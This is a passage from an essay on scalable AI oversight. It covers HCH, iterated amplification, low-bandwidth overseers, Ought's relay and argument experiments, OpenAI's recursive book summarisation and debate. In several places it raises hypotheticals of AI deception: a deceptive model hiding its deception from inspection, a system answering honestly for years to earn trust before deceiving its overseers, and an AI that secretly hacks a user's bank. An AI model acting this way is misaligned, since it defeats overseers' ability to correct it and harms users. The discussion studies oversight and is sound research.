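A model that had learned from thousands of carefully worked comparisons of transit systems might therefore recognise a bad design at a glance, much as AlphaZero's network can evaluate a chess position without searching. If it rejected the design as a whole, its verdict would draw on all those comparisons, and H might never have been able to reach that verdict herself. So a holistic veto late in training need not bring back the original person's limits.

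But AlphaZero's quick evaluations are good partly because wins and losses corrected them, whereas X learns only from the answers of H and her assistants. If those answers undervalued unfamiliar transit designs, X's quick judgement would too. Someone could test for this by fully working through designs that X rejects at a glance and checking how often the detailed comparison supports the rejection. This test would miss a bias that also distorted the detailed comparisons.

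Hubinger considers letting the amplified person reject a whole model. In one proposal, a person assisted by the current model inspects the model in training each time a new version starts supplying the answers it learns to imitate. She checks for deception or other catastrophic behaviour, using inputs designed to make the model fail and tools that reveal its internal workings. Inspecting this often guarantees that she and her assistant are at least as capable as any system the model was trained to imitate.

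But the model could still become more capable than those systems, for instance by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger thinks some of this compression is necessary to keep the method practical. Even if the overseer remained more capable, a deceptive model might hide its deception more easily than she could detect it. The inspection could also be too strict in practice, if training never produced a model transparent enough to pass.

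A variant trains the model directly to lower the amplified person's estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. This makes the rejection part of the training signal, which carries the risk that Bowkis and colleagues see in optimising for approval.

### What a person cannot delegate

Critics of HCH argue that some limits remain however many assistants a person has. Suppose the director cannot tell a competent hydrologist from a confident impostor. She asks her assistants which of two hydrologists to trust, and they disagree. Now she has to decide which assistants are better at judging hydrologists. She can ask about that too, but if she knows too little about hydrology to choose between the experts, she probably can't choose between the assistants either.

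Her limits also affect the result through the question she asks. Suppose she asks whether the dam would survive a severe flood, and nobody thinks to ask whether water is slowly carrying soil out from under it. Every subanswer may be correct, and so may the assembled answer to her question, but she still wrongly concludes that the dam is safe.

A veto has little to do with this kind of failure. If 100 of 1,000 reports miss something crucial because a question was never asked, and the rest are right, accuracy is 90%. The 100 faulty reports look reassuring, so the director accepts them all. If she also rejects a fifth of the other 900, accuracy among the reports she accepts falls to 88%. Her veto does some damage, but removing it would not fix any of the 100 failures.

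Misunderstanding can do the same damage even if she does not split the question herself. She may explain the entire problem to her assistants, and they may still solve a slightly different one because her words only approximate what she wanted to know. If nobody notices the difference, people further down the tree cannot correct it, since they know her purpose only through what she has told them.

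The two sides draw different lessons from human organisations. Christiano and colleagues are encouraged that organisations often outperform individuals despite politics and conflicting interests, which copies of X would not have. Critics see HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. In their experience, organisations fail because information is passed on badly, even though most people in them mean well. New problems rarely divide cleanly, and outsiders struggle to tell who has done a specialised job well. Copies with identical values would still face both difficulties.

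Identical values, however, would remove some causes of failure. Employees in real organisations have reasons to exaggerate their contributions, and managers have to limit spending on people who only coordinate others. An idealised tree could have as many coordinators as it needed. How well the comparison with bureaucracies holds depends on which of these problems causes most of the failures, and neither side has measured that for anything like HCH.

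Large trees may have a further weakness. If a message says that the person at the top urgently needs to hear it, people may keep passing it upwards because it is gripping, whether or not it is true. A tree with more people produces more of these messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. Hubinger calls this memetic selection and hopes that controlling what people in the tree do can prevent it. A holistic veto might help, because a director who distrusts sensational conclusions would stop many of these messages, though she would also stop true warnings that sounded sensational.

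Hubinger also asks whether a tree of people could reproduce intuitive flashes of insight. An experienced dam designer may sense that a spillway is wrong before she can say why. If nobody can break that recognition into subquestions, a scheme that relied only on separate steps would lose it. Letting her reject the whole design would preserve it, but the same rule would give equal weight to an accountant's feeling that something is wrong.

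### More teams, and the questions nobody asks

Defenders answer that the person at the top should not split a hard question alone. She can pass it on unchanged to many groups, which would work more like a scientific community than a chain of command. They try different approaches, criticise one another's work and summarise what they find. People further down can look back at the original question and ask what an ambiguous phrase means. Work inside HCH does not need to be rationed, so more than 99% of it can go into such precautions.

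How much the extra groups help depends on whether they overlook different things. Suppose each group misses a crucial question 30% of the time. If five groups do so independently, all of them miss it on only 0.24% of problems. Now suppose each group still misses the question 30% of the time, but on 10% of problems it would occur to nobody in the tree. If the groups' other omissions are independent, all five miss the question on about 10% of problems, and adding more groups barely lowers that rate. Copies of one person, or people with the same training, are likely to miss many of the same questions.

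If a single group does raise the crucial question, someone has to see that it matters. The director receives four reassuring reports and one that warns of soil washing out from under the dam. If she cannot tell which group understands dams, she may trust the majority. She might do better to ask all five groups to respond to the warning. She would have to notice that they disagree, but she would not have to resolve the disagreement herself.

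Defenders do not claim that HCH could solve every problem, but they expect careful people to admit when a question is beyond them, and perhaps suggest how to make progress, instead of giving a confident wrong answer. This admission resembles the program's "?", but the program has an explicit test for when to stop. A person has to notice that the question is beyond her, and a question that nobody asked produces no contradiction for her to notice.

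The critics reply that running the scheme will not reveal such omissions. If the director does not know that she should have asked a question, she cannot see that its answer is missing from the report. She could ask the tree for a list of important questions, but she would then have to know whether the list was complete. The critics accept that a person thinking alone has the same problem, but they worry that each added layer of delegation may create new ways to lose a question, and that nobody could tell from the output whether a question had been lost.

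Tests on questions with known answers could provide some of this feedback. For example, people who do not know what happened could use the scheme to review the records of dams that later failed for reasons their designers never considered, and testers could count how often the right question comes up. The result would show how that group performs on failures engineers now understand. It would be weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of yet, which are the kind the critics have in mind.

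Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to expect from the people in the tree. Defenders picture H as a hand-picked team with good tools and plenty of data, and are fairly confident that such a team would work out the necessary precautions. They argue that the scheme would hardly need a human if anyone could write down in advance everything H has to do. Critics reply that whenever they raise a problem with HCH, defenders say H will handle it, so the scheme depends on a long list of abilities that nobody has written down or tested. They want to see the list first, because people do not reliably think of the right questions as they go along.

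The two sides disagree less about iterated amplification as someone might actually build it. Defenders find the case for it harder to make than the case for HCH, since a real training process could not use such elaborate structures of teams and critics for every question. The people who provide training examples would have only a constant factor more work, because X learns to imitate the result and they do not have to repeat it. But that factor could be large, and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to cut the redundancy first.

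## Judges who never see the whole problem

The person at the top of an HCH tree reads both the original question and the answer that comes back, so she can still refuse to believe it. In a stricter form of iterated amplification, nobody, including the person at the top, sees enough of the problem to judge the whole answer.

### High and low bandwidth

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the human judge, or overseer, in Christiano's proposal. A high-bandwidth overseer gets a task in ordinary language and has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much as she can, hand out subtasks and look at the results. The water authority's director is this kind of overseer.

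A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a limited set, and this limit applies to the original question and every subanswer. She can pass other material on without reading it. On the dam report, one overseer might learn only that two numbers she can't see have to be multiplied, and another might see a single digit of a flood level. Neither could find a one-in-five chance of failure implausible, because neither would know that the question was about a dam.

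### An argument that corrupts whoever reads it

Christiano's reason for this design was security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies could cope, because two of them would rarely have the urge at once. But ten copies would be no safer than one against what he calls an attack, an input such as a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the work.

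Saunders describes how an attack could spread if the first overseer to read it turns against the project and tries to show it to the others. A larger tree gives the attack more places to start. If each of a million overseers had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. A final veto is a poor defence because whoever holds it has to read the assembled answer, which may contain the attack.

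Christiano's defence is to break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack. He measures the simplicity of a question Q by the probability, µ(Q), that he would think of it if asked for a random question. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so questions he would rarely think of count as complex.

He supposes that half the time he would think of a random question and then pick one of its subquestions. If every question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion is at least 1/32 as probable as all the questions that lead to it combined. It is therefore simpler than the question it came from, as long as that question makes up less than 1/32 of the combined probability. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or thousands of other things.

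An overseer who reads the piece should have little chance of guessing the original question. This condition makes the piece simpler, but it also keeps her from judging the whole. Christiano doubts that he has found the right definition of complexity and expects someone to improve on it.

He also estimates how many questions people could check for attacks. One person trying a new question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, could check about 200,000 in a year, and ten people could check two million. People deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people trying questions at random. He therefore thinks a team could check the equivalent of 100 million (10^8) random questions, and he would feel fairly safe relying on that many. He would feel unsafe with 10^30, and does not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

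Saunders converts these two figures into rough amounts of information:

| Kind of input | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

At the probably safe end of the range, an overseer would read two words at a time. The conversion is loose because it counts every possible combination of words, while Christiano was counting questions that a person might come up with. A natural ten-word question may be far more likely to come up than two words that don't form a question.

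### A judge who could be a table

With a finite set of inputs, someone could write down in advance what the overseer would do with each one and then use the table in her place. Filling in 10^8 entries at thirty seconds each would take one person about 500 years, or 500 people one year. As a practical test, Saunders proposes that anyone who doubts a task could be done by repeatedly consulting such a table should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

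A lookup table doesn't evaluate the dam report as a whole, so it cannot contain a holistic veto, but its entries can still be biased. If the entry for "dam unsafe?" is always "no", the same mistake will recur wherever those two words come up. But someone can find and correct that entry more easily than they can correct a director's disbelief.

The table also moves judgement to an earlier stage. In a discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai objected that overseers working on such small inputs would be "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm, and asked why not just program the algorithm into a computer. Christiano mainly answered that the algorithm might work but be far too slow to run, in which case amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He added that people's responses to even quite small inputs can express much more than hand-written code.

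Someone would still have to know how to split questions into such pieces. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and an AI trained this way would learn from that rather than really learning to reason from people. This made him more nervous about whether the approach would work.

### Knowledge that needs the whole sentence

People who have learned a language from thousands of examples can often translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If no translator may see the whole sentence, the scheme loses this skill. Christiano, who credits the example to Dai, accepts the loss. He thinks that after enough splitting the overseers might know no French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

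A bilingual reader who rejects a finished translation because it sounds wrong is often right. The low-bandwidth design rules out both her veto of the whole translation and the accountant's groundless disbelief in the dam report.

Dai (2018) argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the loss goes well beyond translation. People also use knowledge they cannot spell out to work out what someone meant by a request, or what he would mind. A reader with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so an overseer who sees only fragments will take words too literally without realising it. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make him some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank without detecting that he would think this wrong.

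Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that was easy to avoid. He was more worried about an AI that hides what it does so that the user cannot correct it. Small inputs are meant to prevent that behaviour. He hoped that the system would get better at noticing ambiguity as it grew. The system could also learn from outside sources, including human experts.

Dai thought that using outside sources brought back the original problem. Asking an expert a large question risks corrupting the expert, but asking only small ones loses the knowledge that made the expert worth consulting. He later accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigibility", but Christiano still called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection". In the same discussion, Saunders said he did not know whether any size of input was both large enough for competent work and small enough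 to be safe.

### A picture, one pixel at a time

Recognising a cat seems to require seeing the whole picture, much as translating seems to require seeing the whole sentence. In a comment that Saunders quotes, Christiano tested this with a game. Two debaters see a picture and disagree about what it shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disputes the ears, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

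After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify pictures by working up from the pixels to the ears and then the cat. The judge needs to know that pointy ears count in favour of a cat, but she never has to see for herself that the picture looks like one. Because she needs that knowledge and hears claims about the whole picture during the game, she is not strictly a low-bandwidth overseer.

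Three informal rounds are also very little evidence. The game depends on features that someone can describe, but people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing which differences they are using, so debaters might have nothing to argue about except the verdict. A dishonest debater could also change every pixel so slightly that no single one is clearly false. The specialists' cautious factors in the dam report added up to a large error in much the same way.

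OpenAI built a simpler version in which the judge was an image classifier. The debaters saw a complete handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier, which saw nothing else. The complete image stood in for more information than a human judge could take in.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends this experiment with a judge that sees 4 of a picture's 36 cells. The judge identified 60.6% of handwritten digits when the cells were random. Four cells were enough for 95.8% accuracy when an adviser who saw the whole digit chose them to support a claim about it and the judge had trained on cells chosen this way. Having an opponent choose two of the four cells to undermine the claim did not improve accuracy, as a judge trained for that arrangement was right 92.3% of the time.

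The results were worse for a judge trained only on random cells. The adviser's final answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by between 3.1% and 22.8%, as it got better at choosing persuasive cells. When the adviser had an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level. So showing a judge only a small part of the problem may protect it from a corrupting argument but still let it be misled by the choice of parts. Training the judge on the selected cells largely solved this for digits, but the training used the correct labels, which nobody has for a question beyond human scale.

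### Trusting an intuition on its record

Some experts can solve a problem at once and give no steps to check. *Intuition* quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In Shah's telling, Ramanujan would ask himself what the answer to a hard problem should be, see that it should be a continued fraction, ask himself which one, and have the answer. Shah says this does not sound very decomposable.

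*Intuition* argues that Ramanujan differed from other people only in degree. Most of the steps in all thinking are unconscious, including those needed to catch a ball, and people speak of intuition when they cannot explain a result afterwards. Experts build up these unconscious skills by seeing many cases. If a skill takes 10,000 hours to acquire, splitting that time into 40,000 fifteen-minute sessions, each with a different person, produces no expert. A tree of experts can use the skills its members already have, but it cannot add many new ones.

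Defenders of amplification reply that people can use an intuition without breaking it into parts. The overseers can treat the expert as an outside source and ask, as a further subquestion, whether this process has been right before. Someone who understands no mathematics can answer that by counting past successes and failures, and the count can be a very small input.

The same approach can turn a holistic veto into a piece of evidence. Suppose the water authority's system is right 80% of the time, and someone objects to one of its answers without being able to say why. The objection should change the authority's confidence by an amount that depends on the objector's record:

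| Who objects | Share of wrong answers they object to | Share of right answers they object to | Chance that the answer is wrong, given the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant with no feel for dams | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The director, at her usual rates | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Experienced dam designer | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The accountant's objection changes nothing. The director's objection nearly doubles the chance of an error, which is a good reason to recheck the answer but not to discard it, because it is still probably right. The designer's objection would justify rejecting the answer. None of them has to explain the feeling, and being in charge gives their objections no extra weight.

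The record has to be long enough, because a source that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 12% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. More cases reduce that chance, but if they are all claims that someone can check, they don't show whether the source is reliable on claims that nobody can check. Suppose mathematicians have proved all of Ramanujan's conjectures that they could settle, and the same intuition also led him to claims that nobody can prove or refute. His intuition might be right in general, or it might be right only where someone can check. The record would be the same either way. If the first possibility was nine times as likely as the second to begin with, it is still nine times as likely after a thousand successes.

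For Ramanujan, that starting point seems to give the second possibility too much weight, because it is hard to see why his accuracy should depend on what others can prove. The director's judgment is harder to check. She may have a good record on budgets and repair schedules, where she can compare her judgments with the outcome within a few years. But dams rarely fail, so her record gives little evidence about whether to trust her when she finds a failure estimate unbelievable.

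A source may also give right answers only to earn trust. An AI system with aims of its own could answer accurately for years, then deceive its overseers once they relied on it for something they could not check. Until then, its record would be as good as an honest system's. Overseers would have to know how the system reached its answers to tell the two apart, and they can't learn that from an unexplained intuition.

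### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments to test how well people can work on fragments of a problem. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe one from autumn 2018 in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They recruited 103 programmers to solve mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone new to the problem.

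The players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per puzzle started, whereas one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But the work was unevenly spread, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay work with solo work, and they think practice might have helped. They conclude only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work.

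Forty-one players worked in turn on one Project Euler puzzle, for ten minutes each, and none of them found the mistake, which was in a single line of code. They had a perfect test of the whole answer, because Project Euler can automatically confirm a correct one. A judge who is never wrong about the final answer may therefore be little help to people who have to repair it.

One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the full ten minutes reading them. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players could read everything if they had time, so the relay tested the effects of a severe shortage of time more than those of a restricted view.

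### One step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) restricted what people could see. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

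Each participant saw only one step, so nobody judged the whole argument. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all its subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought compared these two-level arguments with one-level arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and with the bare claim. For each, it chose the passing mark that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

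| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only the bare claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike. With two levels, the method caught 96% of false claims but also rejected 58% of true ones. Ten of the 11 claims it accepted were true. Mistaken rejection remained a problem even without the veto on the whole answer.

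The passing mark helps to explain this. For two-level arguments, Ought took a figure very close to the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step, and rejected the claim if that figure was 23% or less. Participants made about 32 judgements per argument, and one very sceptical person could be enough to get a true claim rejected, so in effect nearly every participant had a veto over one step.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, which made the results sensitive to Ought's choice of settings. When Ought used the median estimate and a passing mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought picked its settings after seeing the data, and says that its results do not show whether two levels work better than one.

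At a setting between these two, Ought studied nine false claims that judges accepted and 12 true ones that they rejected. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, which the rest of the review made fairly clear and no short quotation could convey. Anyone who had read the whole review could have seen immediately that the claim was false. In eight of the nine errors, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

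True claims failed for a similar reason. In six of the 12 cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reader may be able to tell from two paragraphs of a review that a film is good, even if no single sentence states it. But mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 failures, so better preparation might have prevented some of them.

These judges saw far more than a low-bandwidth overseer would. Participants had up to 600 characters to read, about 30 times the 20 letters at the probably unsafe end of Saunders's conversion. The experiment also used claims that people had no prior opinion about, so it cannot show how local checks compare with a holistic veto on a claim that most people would find unbelievable.

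In both the film experiment and the pixel games, the judges lacked evidence that they could have understood if they had seen it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* says that earlier research on debate gave mixed results, with the positive ones coming especially from settings where debaters could supply evidence the judge lacked. But debate can fail even in those settings. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people with limited access to a passage read arguments and counter-arguments about it and could abstain if unsure, but the debate did not help them. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that DeepMind also found no benefit when weaker language models judged closed-book tests of knowledge. The judge's difficulty in those tests is closer to the accountant's than to that of a dam designer with only an afternoon.

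## Book summaries: a judge who has not read the book

Almost anyone who has read a novel can tell whether a summary of it is good. A judge who hasn't read the book is short of time, not understanding, like the dam designer with only an afternoon. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested decomposition on this task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly fiction, using feedback from people who had not read them.

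### A tree of summaries

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore split up each book:

1. It cut the text into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one.
2. It joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, leaving about 20 summaries.
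3. It joined up to eight of those at a time and repeated the process until one summary of the book remained, usually after three rounds of merging in all.

At each step the model also received as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

Paid labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They also chose the better of two summaries by the model, and further training made it less likely to write the kind they rejected. They had to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. At the bottom of the tree that text was a passage from the book, but higher up it was other summaries. A labeller comparing two summaries of an entire novel therefore never looked at the novel. Under these rules, she would never catch a mistake carried up from a lower summary, because repeating it counted as accurate.

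In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say they would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and opening the book when those were confusing or contradictory. They thought this might have limited the build-up of errors. They chose the simpler rule because their models could read so little at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labellers' work harder.

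### Readers who knew the books

For a separate test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. Unlike the judges in training, these labellers could assess the whole answer.

They gave a 6 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries were better. If one summary in each pair really is better, and both readers err independently and equally often, 80% agreement means each reader picks the better one about 89% of the time. Readers with shared tastes could agree just as often while being less accurate.

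Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the individual steps. People rating a step ignored errors in the summaries it started from, whereas someone who had read the book could see all the accumulated errors.

Training on the upper levels of the tree did not help much either. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that merged them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible explanation is that judgements by people who have seen only summaries are useless as feedback. Wu and colleagues offer some support for this, since labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. They also mention a lack of tuning and too little training on the bottom-level passages as possible causes. They had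 no good explanation for the decline in the last model, and could not rule out a bug or chance.

### A dance taken for a marriage proposal

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

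That was a reasonable reading of the passage, and a careful labeller given the same passage might well have accepted it. At the next level up, the proposal would be part of the input, and a summary that left it out would look incomplete because a marriage proposal is usually an important event in a novel. If the model had somehow corrected the proposal to a dance, the labeller would have had to mark the change as inaccurate. Judging each step against its direct input can therefore penalise a step that repairs an earlier mistake.

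Wu and colleagues give other cases in which the parts mislead even though each is handled properly. A detail early in a mystery may become important only when the ending explains it. Love or resentment may build up through moments too small for any chapter summary, and so be missing from the summary of the book. A better summariser of single passages would not solve this, because nothing in the passage would show that those details matter.

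Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, put this limit into a formula. They write the share of the ideal score that a splitting scheme keeps as

ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(combining) × ρ(parts).

The first factor is the share that would survive if every part were processed as well as the scheme allowed and the results were then combined as well as possible. The other two measure the losses from imperfect combining and from mistakes on the parts. If even the best chapter summaries kept only 70% of what a good book summary needs, improving the other two factors could not raise the result above 70%. Someone who rejects the final summary after reading only the chapter summaries may get the combining step redone, but she cannot restore what those summaries left out.

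### What each kind of reader can reject

A person who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can immediately reject a summary that gets the marriage proposal wrong, without finding the passage that caused the error. Her objection may be a holistic veto, but it makes the check more competent because she bases it on evidence from the book that the assembled summary has lost.

A person who has read only the summaries has less information for judging them. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, but Mo then appears at a wedding and sends someone to dance with her mother. The same summary describes Oz, who is Finn's brother, as the brother of a man called Vance. Readers of the book gave this summary 2 out of 7, and 1.5 for accuracy.

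Someone who had not read the book would probably object to the dead guest at the wedding. But a correct summary in which Finn died and then attended the wedding could look just as wrong to her, unless it explained that Finn was a ghost. And she would have no reason to doubt the false claim that Vance had a brother. Many errors in book summaries are similarly plausible. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that 95% of the faithfulness errors made by six summarising systems were additions with no basis in the source, and describes such additions as plausible.

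A judge who has not read the book can sometimes use general knowledge to spot a flaw in its summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, an omission most people would notice. Judges have fewer chances to do this with novels about invented people.

The informed veto takes a lot of labelling time. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as they spent on one task in the tree. In the time they spent producing about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, they could have covered at most 2,000 whole books, so Wu and colleagues could not have had a reader check every training example. But their test needed only 80 readings, or about 4% of those 2,000. Researchers could also use verdicts from a sample of that size to estimate the detection and false rejection rates of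 labellers who had seen only the summaries.

Anyone with access to the tree can check a doubtful claim more quickly by tracing it down to the passage it came from. For the marriage proposal, this might reinforce the mistake, since the passage on its own seems to support it. Labellers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage, so reading all 10 to 13 passages behind one first-level merge would take roughly half an hour. That would probably be enough to reveal the dance, but not a resentment spread over the whole novel.

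A judge who doubts a summary can also send a question down the tree. Wu and colleagues added a question to the instructions at every step so that the model would keep whatever helped to answer it. In a sample of 100 questions about books and films, the final output answered 29 correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The sample was small, the researchers did the marking, and they had to rerun the whole tree for each question. Still, a judge who asks "did he propose?" may get information that she would not get by rejecting the summary.

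Going back to the source seems to matter for AI reviewers too. *Parthenon Law* (2026) gave an AI agent a stored summary of each document in a legal case. On average the summaries did not help, and accuracy still fell as the documents grew longer. The largest losses were on detailed factual work, where the agent used the summaries as a substitute for the documents rather than as a way to find the right page.

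### When a model can read the whole book

The 2,048-token limit no longer applies. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) describes putting entire books into a model's input, some nearly 600,000 tokens long. A model can now do the reading that took Wu and colleagues' labellers 12 hours, so an informed check of every summary no longer looks impractical.

But a model may not be able to use all of a book that fits in its input. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of nearly identical true and false claims, written by people who had read the 67 novels. Models scored 59.8% on average when a sentence or so could settle the claim, but 41.6% when it took the whole book, according to *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026). Those models are now old, but *Too Long, Didn't Model*, published in March 2026, tested seven newer ones on plot, setting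 and the passing of time in novels. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average book in the OpenAI study. Models released since then may do better.

Splitting can therefore still help a model that could read everything at once. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, using models from 2024. Splitting usually did better on summaries and on questions about a text, because the models handled long inputs poorly. It did worse at inferring characters from dialogue, which depends on clues scattered through the text. The marriage proposal is closer to this case, although a single chapter would have been enough to correct it.

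More recent work also suggests that the benefit of splitting a text depends on its length. In a recursive language model, the model keeps a long text outside its input and calls copies of itself to read parts of it. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that this often did worse than direct reading on texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, or just under 100,000 words. Recursion can do better on harder long texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result in which the small model GPT-5-mini, working recursively, beat the full GPT-5 reading directly, at a lower cost per question. An ordinary novel is close to the length at which splitting starts to help.

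A scheme can also split the book and still consult it later, much as Wu and colleagues had wanted their labellers to do. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, let a Llama model see extracts from the source while it merged summaries. They then checked each claim in its summary of one novel against the book:

| What the model worked from | Correct claims | Claims that contradict the book | Claims not in the book |
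|---|---|---|---|
| Lower summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| The book in one pass, cut to fit | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Lower summaries and extracts | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Extracts only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The gap between the first and third rows comes from one book, so a handful of claims could account for it. But using both also scored better in an automatic comparison with expert summaries of 194 books. The one-pass result is weak evidence about reading a complete book, because the model was not always given the end. Ou and Lapata did not check more books by hand because of the cost. They cite an estimate of $200 to $250 and ten hours' work per book, on top of reading time.

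Another remedy is to link the parts more carefully. *Rethinking Document Indexing for LLM-based Analysis* (2026) describes a system that reads every part of a document twice. The second time, it has a record of the people and events found in the other parts, so it can connect a passage to a character introduced elsewhere.

In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 questions that each needed evidence from at least two chapters of a serialised story. The model answered 17.6% correctly from excerpts found by a search, and 89.8% from a structured record of who knew what, and when. The researchers designed that record for such questions, and had removed any question answerable from a single excerpt. The search did almost as badly on a separate set of questions that needed only one passage, so part of the gap comes from poor searching.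 Still, a model can answer many questions about a whole story without rereading it if an earlier step has kept the right connections.

For a book of ordinary length, the labellers' lack of time is no longer a strong reason to judge the final summary without the book. A model could read the novel and object to the marriage proposal in the summary. Someone who hadn't read the novel would want to know how often the model's objections are right, which people could find out by reading a few dozen books. For archives that no model can read in one pass, someone would still have to split the work.

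## Debate: when the conclusion looks false and no faulty step can be found

Someone who doubts a book summary can check it against the book. When an answer rests on a long argument, they have to find the faulty step, which a judge short of time or understanding usually can't do. Debate gives this job to a second AI system, which wins if it finds the faulty step.

### One disputed claim instead of the whole answer

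In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters each commit to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues chose to end the debate when one debater gives up hope of changing the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide, because she would have felt able to decide before anyone mentioned the passport. A holistic veto at that point would have kept her from hearing the information she needed.

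The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. A full comparison of Bali and Alaska would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in each month, but a debater who switches to a new argument loses. Irving and colleagues compare such a debate to a game of Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. The result of one game between strong players is evidence about who had the better position.

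All this depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper describes whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

### Why the theory needs unlimited computing power

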